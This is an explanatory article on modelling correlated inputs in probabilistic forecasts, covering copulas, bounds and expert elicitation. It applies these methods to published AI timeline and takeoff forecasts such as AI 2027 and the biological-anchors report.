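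| Scenario | Hardware requirement | Scanning date as drawn | Scanning date after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²¹ | 2044 | 2044 |
| 2 | 10¹⁷ | 2051 | 2038 |
| 3 | 10²³ | 2038 | 2060 |
| 4 | 10¹⁹ | 2047 | 2047 |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | 2060 | 2051 |

The rank correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, but the last two columns contain the same five dates. The method leaves the marginals unchanged and reaches the chosen correlation only approximately (SAS, *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation*, 2021). The documentation for *cornode*, a function that applies the method in the programming language R, therefore tells users to check the result. In *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, Henke (2021) judges how well the method works by the gap between the target correlation and the one achieved.

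Reordering can also break existing links. If each scanning date came from a scenario with its own budget, moving the dates separates them from those budgets. The shape of the joint distribution also depends on which scores the analyst chooses, according to aggregate's software guide *The Iman-Conover Method*. Scores from a normal distribution give roughly the same result as a Gaussian copula.

### Asking for conditional probabilities in sequence

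A forecaster can also estimate the probability of one input, then the second given the first, then the third given both. For example, hardware might have a 60% chance of being ready by 2045, scanning a 50% chance if hardware is ready, and neuroscience a 40% chance if both are ready. The chance of having all three by then is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%.

This multiplication doesn't assume independence, as long as the forecaster has adjusted the second and third figures for what came before. Suppose scanning has only a 20% chance if hardware isn't ready. Its overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%. A forecaster who used 38% instead of the conditional 50% would get about 9% for all three. The same calculation can reveal inconsistent estimates. For example, a forecaster who had separately put scanning's overall chance at 25% would need to revise at least one estimate.

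People can also confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. If the chance of being ready is 60% for scanning, 20% for neuroscience and 18% for both, then scanning is 90% likely to be ready if neuroscience is, but neuroscience is only 30% likely to be ready if scanning is.

The method can represent any pattern of dependence, but the number of questions grows quickly with the number of conditions. A forecaster needs seven probabilities to describe every combination of three yes-or-no conditions, and 4,095 for twelve conditions. A Gaussian copula for twelve quantities needs only twelve marginal distributions and 66 correlations. Longer lists of conditions are also harder to imagine, and Werner and colleagues report that experts became more concerned about the questions as the lists grew.

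### Calculating bounds

A forecaster who doesn't know how two conditions are related can still calculate the lowest and highest probability that both hold, from the limits in the earlier section on combined probabilities. Ferson and colleagues call these the Fréchet limits and show how to narrow them if the forecaster knows only whether the dependence is positive or negative. If hardware has a 60% chance of being ready and scanning has a 30% chance, the limits are:

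| What the forecaster knows | Chance that both are ready |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the dependence | 0–30% |
| The dependence is not negative | 18–30% |
| The dependence is not positive | 0–18% |
| The two are independent | 18% |

Similar bounds exist for sums, such as the total length of two successive stages of research. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had asked how much the marginals alone can tell us about a sum, and Makarov published the answer in 1981. To find the bounds on P(X + Y ≤ z), an analyst considers every way of splitting z into x + y:

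largest value of F(x) + G(y) − 1 ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ smallest value of F(x) + G(y)

If the left side is below 0 or the right side is above 1, the analyst uses 0 or 1 instead.

For example, suppose two consecutive stages are each equally likely to take any time from 5 to 15 years. If they are independent, there is a 92% chance of finishing both within 26 years. If their dependence is unknown, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The lower bound comes from splitting the 26 years into 13 + 13. Each stage has an 80% chance of finishing within 13 years, so the chance that both do is at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 60%.

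Varying the correlation in a Gaussian copula would not reveal the full range. As the correlation rises from −1 to 1, the probability falls from 100% to 80%. It reaches 60% only if, whenever the first stage takes more than 11 years, the second takes just long enough to make the total slightly more than 26. This relationship may be implausible for research projects, but it is consistent with the marginals.

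Knowing the correlation often narrows the bounds very little. Ferson and colleagues added two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Specifying a correlation of zero removed almost none of the uncertainty about the sum's distribution, and none in the tails. A correlation of 0.5 helped slightly more, but the bounds in the tails were still nearly as wide as with no information.

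Bounds avoid unjustified assumptions, but they don't show which value in the range is most likely. They are most useful when the whole range supports the same decision.

### Asking experts about dependence

Except when calculating bounds without any information about dependence, someone has to judge how the inputs are related. Few experts on microscopes have an opinion about a correlation coefficient, but they can say how they would revise an estimate if another quantity proved high. The following answers all correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 if the quantities have a joint normal distribution:

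| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| If the hardware requirement proves to be at your 70th percentile, at what percentile do you expect the scanning date to be? | 60th |
| If the hardware requirement is above your median, how likely is scanning to be later than your median date? | 67% |
| In two independent cases, if the first has the lower hardware requirement, how likely is it also to have the earlier scanning date? | 67% |

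For the first question, Clemen and Reilly get the rank correlation by dividing the expected percentile shift in one quantity by the shift in the other. After learning that hardware was 20 percentiles above the median, the expert moved the scanning date 10 percentiles above its median, so the rank correlation is 10/20 = 0.5. The third question works well for people's heights and weights because there are many people to compare, but it is less natural for brain emulation, where experts would have to imagine two separate worlds.

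Clemen and Reilly tested these approaches on 58 business students. The students estimated the links between three pairs of financial returns, using a direct estimate of the correlation and versions of the first and third questions in the table. For each method, the average error was about 0.25. This is how the direct estimates compared with the correlations in 20 years of data:

| Pair of monthly returns | Actual correlation | Average estimate | Average error of one student |
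|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chrysler and an index of car companies | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The students recognised which links were stronger, but underestimated the two strongest.

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking people to judge dependence, in two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers and was not prone to mathematically inconsistent ones. Participants also found it the easiest method. A seven-point verbal scale, from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive", performed well. Asking for the probability that two things would both happen was the least accurate method and often produced impossible correlations. Werner and colleagues add that the participants were MBA students with some statistical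 training, who judged relationships such as those between height and weight or between different shares.

Other studies in the review by Werner and colleagues are less favourable to direct estimates. In one, 14 experts with statistical training judged links between sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in the air in Alabama. The three most accurate experts had estimated correlations directly, but the group that answered conditional questions did better on average. The groups used different versions of the model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the questions had caused the difference. In another study, experts did best when they gave low, middle and high estimates of one quantity, given the exact value of another. This method suits technology forecasters, who already give estimates as ranges.

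Averaging correlation estimates also improves them. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging across experts generally helped much more than averaging several methods used by one expert, and that averaging only the best experts helped most. But Werner and colleagues describe a study in which the experts best at estimating single quantities were not the best at estimating dependence, so a good record of forecasting dates doesn't show that someone is good at judging correlations.

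All these tests used quantities whose true relationship researchers could measure. Students may also have seen thousands of people of different heights and weights, while forecasters have no past examples of human brain emulation to learn from. The results are therefore better evidence about how to ask the question than about how accurate forecasters' answers will be.

### Where a single correlation misleads

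A single correlation can hide a link that changes with the level of detail. In the shared-cause example, levels 4 and 5 had the same central scanning date, but level 6 delayed scanning by 20 years. A joint normal distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlation gives quite different predictions:

| If the hardware requirement proves to be | Expected scanning date, shared-cause model | Expected scanning date, joint normal distribution |
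|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2040 | 2038 |
| 10²² | 2040 | 2046 |
| 10²⁵ | 2060 | 2052 |

The correlation of 0.49 spreads the dependence evenly over the whole range, making it too strong between levels 4 and 5 and too weak between levels 5 and 6.

Like the joint normal distribution, a Gaussian copula understates how often extremes occur together if they have a common cause. Suppose each part has a 1% chance of being extremely early, and the same possible breakthrough accounts for half of that chance. If one part is that early, the other has at least a 50% chance of being that early too. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 would put that chance at 13%. Werner and colleagues cite the Gaussian copula's wide use in finance before the 2008 crash as an example of poor practice.

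To estimate this kind of link, an analyst can ask experts what might cause one extreme and how likely each cause would be to produce the other. Suppose scanning is extremely late. An expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the reason is a need for molecular detail, a 30% chance that it is a collapse in funding and a 20% chance that it is a staining problem. If these causes would make hardware extremely late with probabilities of 80%, 40% and 5%, the chance that hardware is extremely late too is

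0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 53%

Actuaries who tried such questions found them easy to answer, according to the method's developers.

Correlations for several pairs can also contradict each other. For three quantities, they are possible only if

1 + 2 r₁₂ r₁₃ r₂₃ − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² ≥ 0

Suppose a forecaster sets the correlation between hardware and scanning at 0.7, and the correlation between scanning and neuroscience also at 0.7. The correlation between hardware and neuroscience must then be at least −0.02. No joint distribution could combine the first two correlations with a value of −0.3 for the third, even though −0.3 might seem reasonable by itself.

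Even moderate errors can cause this problem. Clemen and Reilly raised each of four correlations by 0.25, lowered it by 0.25 or left it unchanged, and five of the 81 combinations were impossible. Some software adjusts impossible combinations automatically, but it is better to ask the experts which answer they want to change. A shared-cause model avoids the problem because its correlations come from an actual joint distribution.

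### Are guessed correlations worse than none?

Critics of guessed correlations argue that they add false precision. A forecaster who doesn't know how scanning and neuroscience are related learns nothing by entering 0.4 as their correlation, but the output may look more scientific. Some official methods also use fixed values. *enforceRankCorrelation* (Martinez, 2015) documents a program for US Geological Survey assessments of oil and gas. The program sets the correlation between the area a well drains and the amount it will produce at 0.5, both for the best parts of a deposit and for the rest.

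The usual reply is that independence is also an assumption. Leaving out a correlation sets it to exactly zero, which is just as precise as 0.4. Independence also rules out relationships that produce no correlation. Ferson and colleagues object to assuming independence by default when evidence is missing. Werner et al. (2018), in *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment*, consider structured expert judgement the most sensible solution when data are missing and independence is not a suitable assumption.

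One person's guess at a correlation can be better than assuming zero if the true link is strong, but worse if it is weak. In the experiment with business students, assuming zero for the two stock indices would have produced an error of 0.95, while a typical student was wrong by 0.19. For Chrysler and Eli Lilly, assuming zero would have produced an error of 0.17, compared with 0.32 for a typical student. The students' average estimate for that pair was only 0.08 too high, so averaging several people's guesses can be worthwhile even for a fairly weak link.

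Errors in a correlation may also matter less than they seem to. Clemen and Reilly modelled a hypothetical airline's decision to buy an aircraft. Treating the inputs as independent, rather than using the chosen correlations, hardly changed the expected profit but raised its standard deviation from about $20,200 to $23,600. When they reran the model with the 76 possible sets of altered correlations, the standard deviation stayed within 13% of the original figure in half of them. Over all the correlations they tried, including extreme ones, it ranged from about $9,500 to $45,200. In this one example, a rough estimate of the correlations therefore removed much of the uncertainty about the spread of profit.

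The critics are right if nobody can explain why two inputs should be linked, or even say whether the link is positive or negative. In that case, bounds or a range of correlations represent the forecaster's knowledge better than a single guess. The critics are also right to object to 66 separate guesses if a few shared causes would explain most of the links.

But if the forecaster can name an important shared cause, a correlation of zero is harder to defend than a nonzero guess. The level of detail that brain emulation needs is such a cause, because it affects both hardware and scanning requirements, as long as the forecaster is seriously unsure what that level is. Modelling the level of detail directly also answers part of the objection, because other people can question assumptions about brains and microscopes more easily than a correlation of 0.4.

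### Checking an existing forecast

Readers can check a published forecast for missing dependence without rebuilding it:

1. **Find where the inputs meet.** Note where the forecast multiplies probabilities, adds quantities or takes the latest of several dates.
2. **Look for links.** For each important pair, imagine that one input proves much higher than expected. If that would change the estimate of the other, write down why.
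3. **Calculate the bounds.** If the decision would be the same at both ends of the range, the dependence doesn't need a better model.
4. **Split the forecast by shared cause.** If one uncertain fact explains the link, redo the calculation for each possible value of that fact. Then average the results, weighted by the probability of each value.
5. **Try several correlations.** If there is no clear cause but the link is probably positive, compare results for 0, 0.2 and 0.6, which covers the defaults that cost estimators use. Check that the correlations are possible together, and report the range of results.
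6. **Test what the model implies.** Pick an extreme value of one input and look at the scenarios that contain it. If the other inputs in those scenarios look implausible, change the model of the link, even if the overall correlation seems right.

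## Linked inputs in AI timeline forecasts

Some published AI forecasts link their inputs at a stated correlation, some sample them independently, and a few don't specify whether their inputs are linked. The earliest quantitative forecasts estimated the brain's computing power and when computers would match it.

### Several estimates of one brain

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. His figures suit neuromorphic AI better than emulation because he was estimating the computing power needed to match human abilities, not to reproduce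 one person's brain.

Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's own summary, describes four methods:

| Method | What it starts from | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals crossing synapses, and the operations needed to model each one | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional, simple model of the retina | Detecting edges and motion, scaled up to the whole brain | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
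| Functional, neural networks that predict the retina's output | The same scaling | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | A network that classifies images, scaled up (high-end version) | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's 20 watts, and the least energy that erasing a bit can take | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Signals crossing synapses, and the ratio of computing to communication in supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

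The mechanistic and communication methods share an input, the rate at which neurons fire. For the mechanistic estimate, Carlsmith multiplied 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals per second, then allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal. The communication estimate, by the research group AI Impacts, is also based on signals crossing synapses. If neurons fire ten times as often as these researchers assume, both estimates are ten times too low.

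The limit method uses the brain's energy supply instead, so an error about firing rates wouldn't affect its calculation. But the brain may not compute the way the method assumes. Carlsmith trusted the bound partly because experts did and partly because the other methods gave lower figures. He also suspected that the experts he consulted were more sympathetic than most to low estimates.

The overlap around 10¹³–10¹⁷ is stronger evidence than one estimate would be, but weaker than four independent ones, partly because all the methods are limited by how little is known about the way the brain processes information. Neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal.

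### From biological anchors to takeoff speeds

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing it would take to train, rather than run, an AI that could transform the economy. Her anchors included the computing a brain does in a human lifetime, the computing done by evolution, and several ways of training a neural network about as large as the brain. She weighted the anchors and compared the resulting distribution with a central projection of the computing a project could afford each year, which gave a median date of about 2050.

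Cotra mixed the anchors instead of multiplying them, so she didn't need to know how they were correlated. But most of them started from the same estimate of the brain's computing power, so an error in that estimate could make those anchors wrong together. Her single central projection also didn't allow for the possibility that hardware prices, spending and algorithms could together make the timeline earlier or later than she projected.

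Something like that seems to have happened to her estimate. A retrospective passage in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* attributes its failure to one large error about algorithmic progress and a few smaller errors, all in the same direction.

Tom Davidson extended the framework in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times more "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. His median estimate of the time needed was three years.

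The most important possible link is between the effective compute needed for full automation and the size of this gap. If the last tasks to be automated are unusually hard, both are large, so AI arrives late and the last stage of automation is slow. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a short announcement, reports that the group coded the model and ran it with 10,000 sets of inputs, but doesn't state whether related inputs were sampled jointly. A second, "aggressive" run changed only the distribution for the training requirement, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how a correlation would affect the results.

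Coefficient Giving published a chart that plots the date of full automation against the length of the takeoff. Both depend on how fast effective compute grows, so they would have been related even if the inputs had been independent. A link between two outputs therefore doesn't show that the forecaster linked any inputs.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced a later model, reports that computing and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. His settings gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence, but with new data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. One case is weak evidence, but two important inputs were too pessimistic at the same time, as they had been for Cotra.

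### The linked gaps in AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the scenario's first major milestone, a "superhuman coder", would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that could do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

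Their preferred method starts when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that takes experts about eight hours each. It then adds up the time needed to close several gaps between these tasks and real work. Each gap is measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate. These are Lifland's estimates for the six that the program draws together:

| Gap | Median (months) | 80% range (months) |
|---|---|---|
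| Handling large codebases | 3 | 0.5–18 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 0.8–45 |
| Managing several interacting projects | 1.4 | 0.5–4 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5–6 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 1–48 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1–30 |

A footnote gives the correlation as 0.7, and the program imposes it with a Gaussian copula. Lifland and Jurkovic included it because they thought the difficulties of achieving the various capabilities were probably correlated. A seventh gap, the length of task an AI can complete, comes from a separate simulation.

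They didn't report a run without the correlation, but Lifland's figures allow a rough comparison:

| Total of the six gaps | Independent | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All six shorter than their medians | 1.6% | 22% |
| Average | 68 months | 68 months |
| Standard deviation | 100 months | 146 months |
| Approximate median | 38 months | 29 months |

The last row comes from a log-normal distribution fitted to the average and standard deviation, so it shows the direction of the change better than its exact size. The median falls because the gaps are so skewed. Most scenarios contain at least one very long gap when the gaps are independent, but correlation concentrates the long gaps in the same few scenarios, so the rest finish sooner. Correlation therefore makes the typical forecast earlier and the worst delays longer. Both effects would be smaller in calendar time, because the program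 also speeds up progress as AI takes over more of the research.

A correlation of 0.7 is much higher than the correlation of about 0.2 that Smart found among the costs of spacecraft parts. The higher figure seems defensible, since the same companies are working on all six gaps with the same kind of model. But it is a guess, and a version without the correlation would have been a useful comparison.

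Lifland did report the effect of changing another link, between the "time horizon" of AI systems and the chance that its growth accelerates. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the systems can complete with a given reliability. The forecast extrapolates this horizon, which might double faster and faster. In the first version, the chance of this did not depend on how long the horizon already was. Lifland thought the argument for acceleration was stronger at long horizons, so in May 2025 he made the chance start lower and rise as the horizon grew.

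The new schedule moved the median five months later in a simpler method that extrapolates the time horizon alone. In the method with gaps, it moved the median one month earlier, which is within the noise of 5,000 simulations. The schedule changed the probabilities as well as the link, so even the five-month shift doesn't measure the effect of dependence alone.

The two methods are also less independent than they appear. In April 2025, Lifland's medians were 2027 for the simpler method and 2028 for the one with gaps. But both relied on time-horizon measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and on the same guesses about how the trend would change. They also shared a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that this error had shifted the median by about nine months.

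### Does early AI mean a fast takeoff?

In December 2025, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others replaced these methods with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which can replace a project's whole coding staff. After that, progress depends mainly on "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* specifies correlations between the inputs that govern how quickly coding improves and those that govern how quickly research taste improves, but doesn't give their size. In its simulations, fast takeoffs are more common when a superhuman coder arrives early. Research accelerates at least as sharply after full automation as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

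The specified correlations explain only part of this. Some inputs also strengthen the effects of automation both before and after the milestone, and the builders didn't report the two contributions separately.

A third contribution is probably the later date of the automated coder itself, because computing power grows more slowly by then. One of the builders reached this conclusion in the discussion under the post. A reader had changed an input that affects only how fast time horizons grow, and the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to over four. The builder then delayed the automated coder to about the same date by changing a different input, and got the same takeoff of four years and two months.

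Kokotajlo doubts that early AI and fast takeoffs go together. He argues that if AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated so much computing power that takeoff could be extremely fast, especially if the first successful methods use it wastefully. The model gives more weight to how fast computing power is growing, while his argument is about how much already exists. Both matter, so the sign of the correlation is uncertain as well as its size. Forecasters who care about the time between the two milestones should therefore test both positive and negative correlations.

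### Eight inputs drawn separately

The AI 2027 group's models have dozens of inputs, and critics have found them hard to follow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses eight inputs. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks in AI research almost instantly, researchers can concentrate on the rest and get 1 / (1 − f) times as much done, or twice as much when f is 0.5. Better AI then speeds up further AI research.

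Kwa stated that he drew the inputs independently. The only exceptions are the exponents for labour and computing, which he calculated from two independent draws, one for the combined returns to labour and computing and one for labour's share of that total. If the total is 0.9 and labour's share is 25%, the exponents are 0.225 for labour and 0.675 for computing. Raising labour's share to 35% changes them to 0.315 and 0.585. One rises as the other falls, so they are negatively dependent.

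The assumption of independence matters most for late dates. According to Kwa, AI research would reach 99% automation after 2036 only if software improvements became harder to find and each improvement automated little additional work. If each condition has a 10% chance, a correlation of 0.5 between the two inputs would make the combination about three times as likely as it would be if they were independent.

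AI research might depend heavily on judgement that is hard to test and therefore hard to train. This would both slow software progress and leave more work for people, which is some reason to expect the two to be linked.

The model also uses fixed paths for computing power and the number of human researchers, both of which grow more slowly after 2029. A collapse in investment would reduce both, but none of the simulations includes such a collapse. Kwa thought that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. His simulations include neither possibility, so they can't show how likely a long delay is.

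### Three methods, one answer

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two ways for the AI Futures Model to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The simplest version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's median for the current uplift is 2, which means that engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it. He expects the added speed, which is the uplift minus 1, to double every five months, and an automated coder to correspond to an uplift of 20. The added speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. With his lower bound for the current uplift, 1.04, it would take 8.9 doublings, or nearly four years.

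The builders run the model with each method and combine the results in a weighted mixture. This is cautious, because a mixture doesn't become narrower just because its parts agree. Kokotajlo, however, became somewhat more confident because he was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer "independently".

The three methods use different measurements to set the capability that an automated coder needs, but they share the rest of the model. The same projections of computing power, staff and software progress determine when AI reaches that capability, so an error in any of them shifts all three dates. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for every method. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

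If each method's date has a standard deviation of three years, the average of three independent dates has a standard deviation of 1.7 years. If the dates have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the average has a standard deviation of 2.7 years, only slightly less than that of a single method. Kokotajlo's extra confidence was small, and little more would be justified because the methods share projections.

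A fourth check compares real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. It suggested that real progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and at 75% an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check is only partly separate because one of its measures, how much AI speeds up AI software research as a whole, is closely related to coding uplift.

Brendan Halstead, who also helped build the model, made two adjustments that account for dependence. He treated early signs of good research taste as evidence that human-level coding was also closer. When he changed the distribution of dates for the automated coder, he reweighted whole simulations instead of drawing new takeoff lengths separately, which kept each date paired with the takeoff the model had produced for it.

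### Multiplying ten steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders came to a very different conclusion in 2023. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely*, they asked for AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including physical work. They listed ten things that would all have to happen:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
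| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| The production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

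The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. A common objection to such lists is that the steps depend on each other. For example, a world that has invented the algorithms and made them cheap to run would have strong reasons to build more chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If so, multiplying them is correct however strongly the steps depend on each other.

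That answers the mathematical objection, but the figures may still be too low for conditional probabilities. In an invented example, five steps each have a 40% chance of success when judged alone. There is a 20% chance that AI progress turns out to be easy, in which case each step has an 85% chance, and an 80% chance that it turns out to be hard, in which case each has a 29% chance. Each success is evidence that progress is easy, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 40% for the first step to 53%, 67%, 77% and 82% for the others. Their product is 9%, compared with 1% if the five steps were independent.

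The first five figures in the table don't rise like this. The later steps may be harder in themselves, and the authors argued for each figure separately, so this doesn't prove a mistake. But a reader who believes in a strong shared cause has reason to ask how much lower the later figures would have been without the earlier successes.

The last five steps reduce the product by a factor of 2.7. This reduction is correct only if the first five figures assume a world without disruptions such as wars and regulation. If those figures already allow for such disruptions, a world in which the first five steps all succeed has mostly avoided being derailed, and the last five figures should be close to 100%.

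A high forecast requires more than dependence between the steps. Even the 9% in the example falls to about 3% after the last five steps. Ten steps must average 79% to give a 10% forecast, while the authors' figures average 58% (both are geometric means). Most of the disagreement with the AI Futures group is therefore about the individual steps and about the milestone, since an automated coder needs neither robots nor a price below $25 an hour.

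### Drawing each step from a different person

Froolow's 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk* also multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, but to estimate the chance of a catastrophe rather than a date. The six steps come from another report by Carlsmith and describe how people could build powerful AI, fail to align it with their intentions and lose control of it. Froolow gathered many people's estimates for each step, drew one estimate per step at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this many times. Most of the simulated worlds had a risk of only a few per cent, but some had a very high risk.

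The probabilities in Carlsmith's argument are conditional, so one person can correctly multiply their own six answers. But the simulation may combine a pessimist's answer to the first step with an optimist's answer to the second. Conditional probabilities don't prevent this because they account for links between events, not between people's errors.

Suppose that half of all respondents answer 90% to every step and the other half answer 30%:

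| How the program draws the six answers | Average risk | Typical results |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each step | 4.7% | 2% or less in two thirds of the draws |
| All six from the same person | 27% | 53% in half of the draws, under 0.1% in the other half |

Drawing each answer separately makes the typical world look safe because six high answers rarely come up together. Drawing all six answers from the same person gives an average nearly six times as high. Real respondents are less consistent than this, so the effect on Froolow's result would be smaller, but it would be in the same direction if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others.

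Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found evidence of such consistency in a related area. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The link isn't automatic, since someone might expect AI to arrive late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Froolow's conclusion that most of the probability lies in low-risk worlds therefore depends much more on the inputs being independent than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion does.

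### The route that doesn't copy the brain

By late 2026, AI that doesn't copy the brain is far ahead of AI that does. Companies build it by training neural networks with enormous amounts of data and computing power. It already does much of the coding at leading AI companies. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive at coding, although Kokotajlo thought the true figure was closer to two. In early results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers can be checked.

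The Uncertain Future included the claim that this route would probably succeed first, but gave users no way to enter that claim as an input. The claim now looks right, because neuromorphic AI in the tool's sense still lacks the necessary scans and neuron models, and nobody has convincingly reproduced a worm's behaviour.

This makes the tool's independence assumption almost irrelevant to the question it was built to answer. Suppose AI trained on data has an 80% chance of reaching human level by some year, and AI copied from the brain has a 2% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 80.4%. If they are linked, the chance still falls between 80% and 82%. The links that matter for the date of human-level AI are now those within the faster route, such as those between computing power, algorithms and research taste.

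The link between the routes has become more important for brain emulation. Consider a forecaster in 2009 who gave each route a 10% chance of succeeding by a certain year and assumed normally distributed dates with a correlation of 0.5. On learning that the first route had succeeded by that year, the forecaster should have raised the second route's chance to 32%.

How much progress in AI should raise the estimated chance of brain emulation depends on what the two routes have in common. Cheaper computing helps both, and AI tools speed up the tracing of neurons. But the success of trained networks provides little evidence about which molecules a brain scan must record, and it removes one of the main commercial reasons for copying a brain. A forecaster can account for these opposing effects by estimating the date of emulation separately for a future in which AI soon automates most research and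 for one in which it doesn't. If emulation by 2050 has a 40% chance in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, and the first case is 80% likely, the overall chance is 34%. Of that, 32 percentage points come from futures in which AI has already automated most research.
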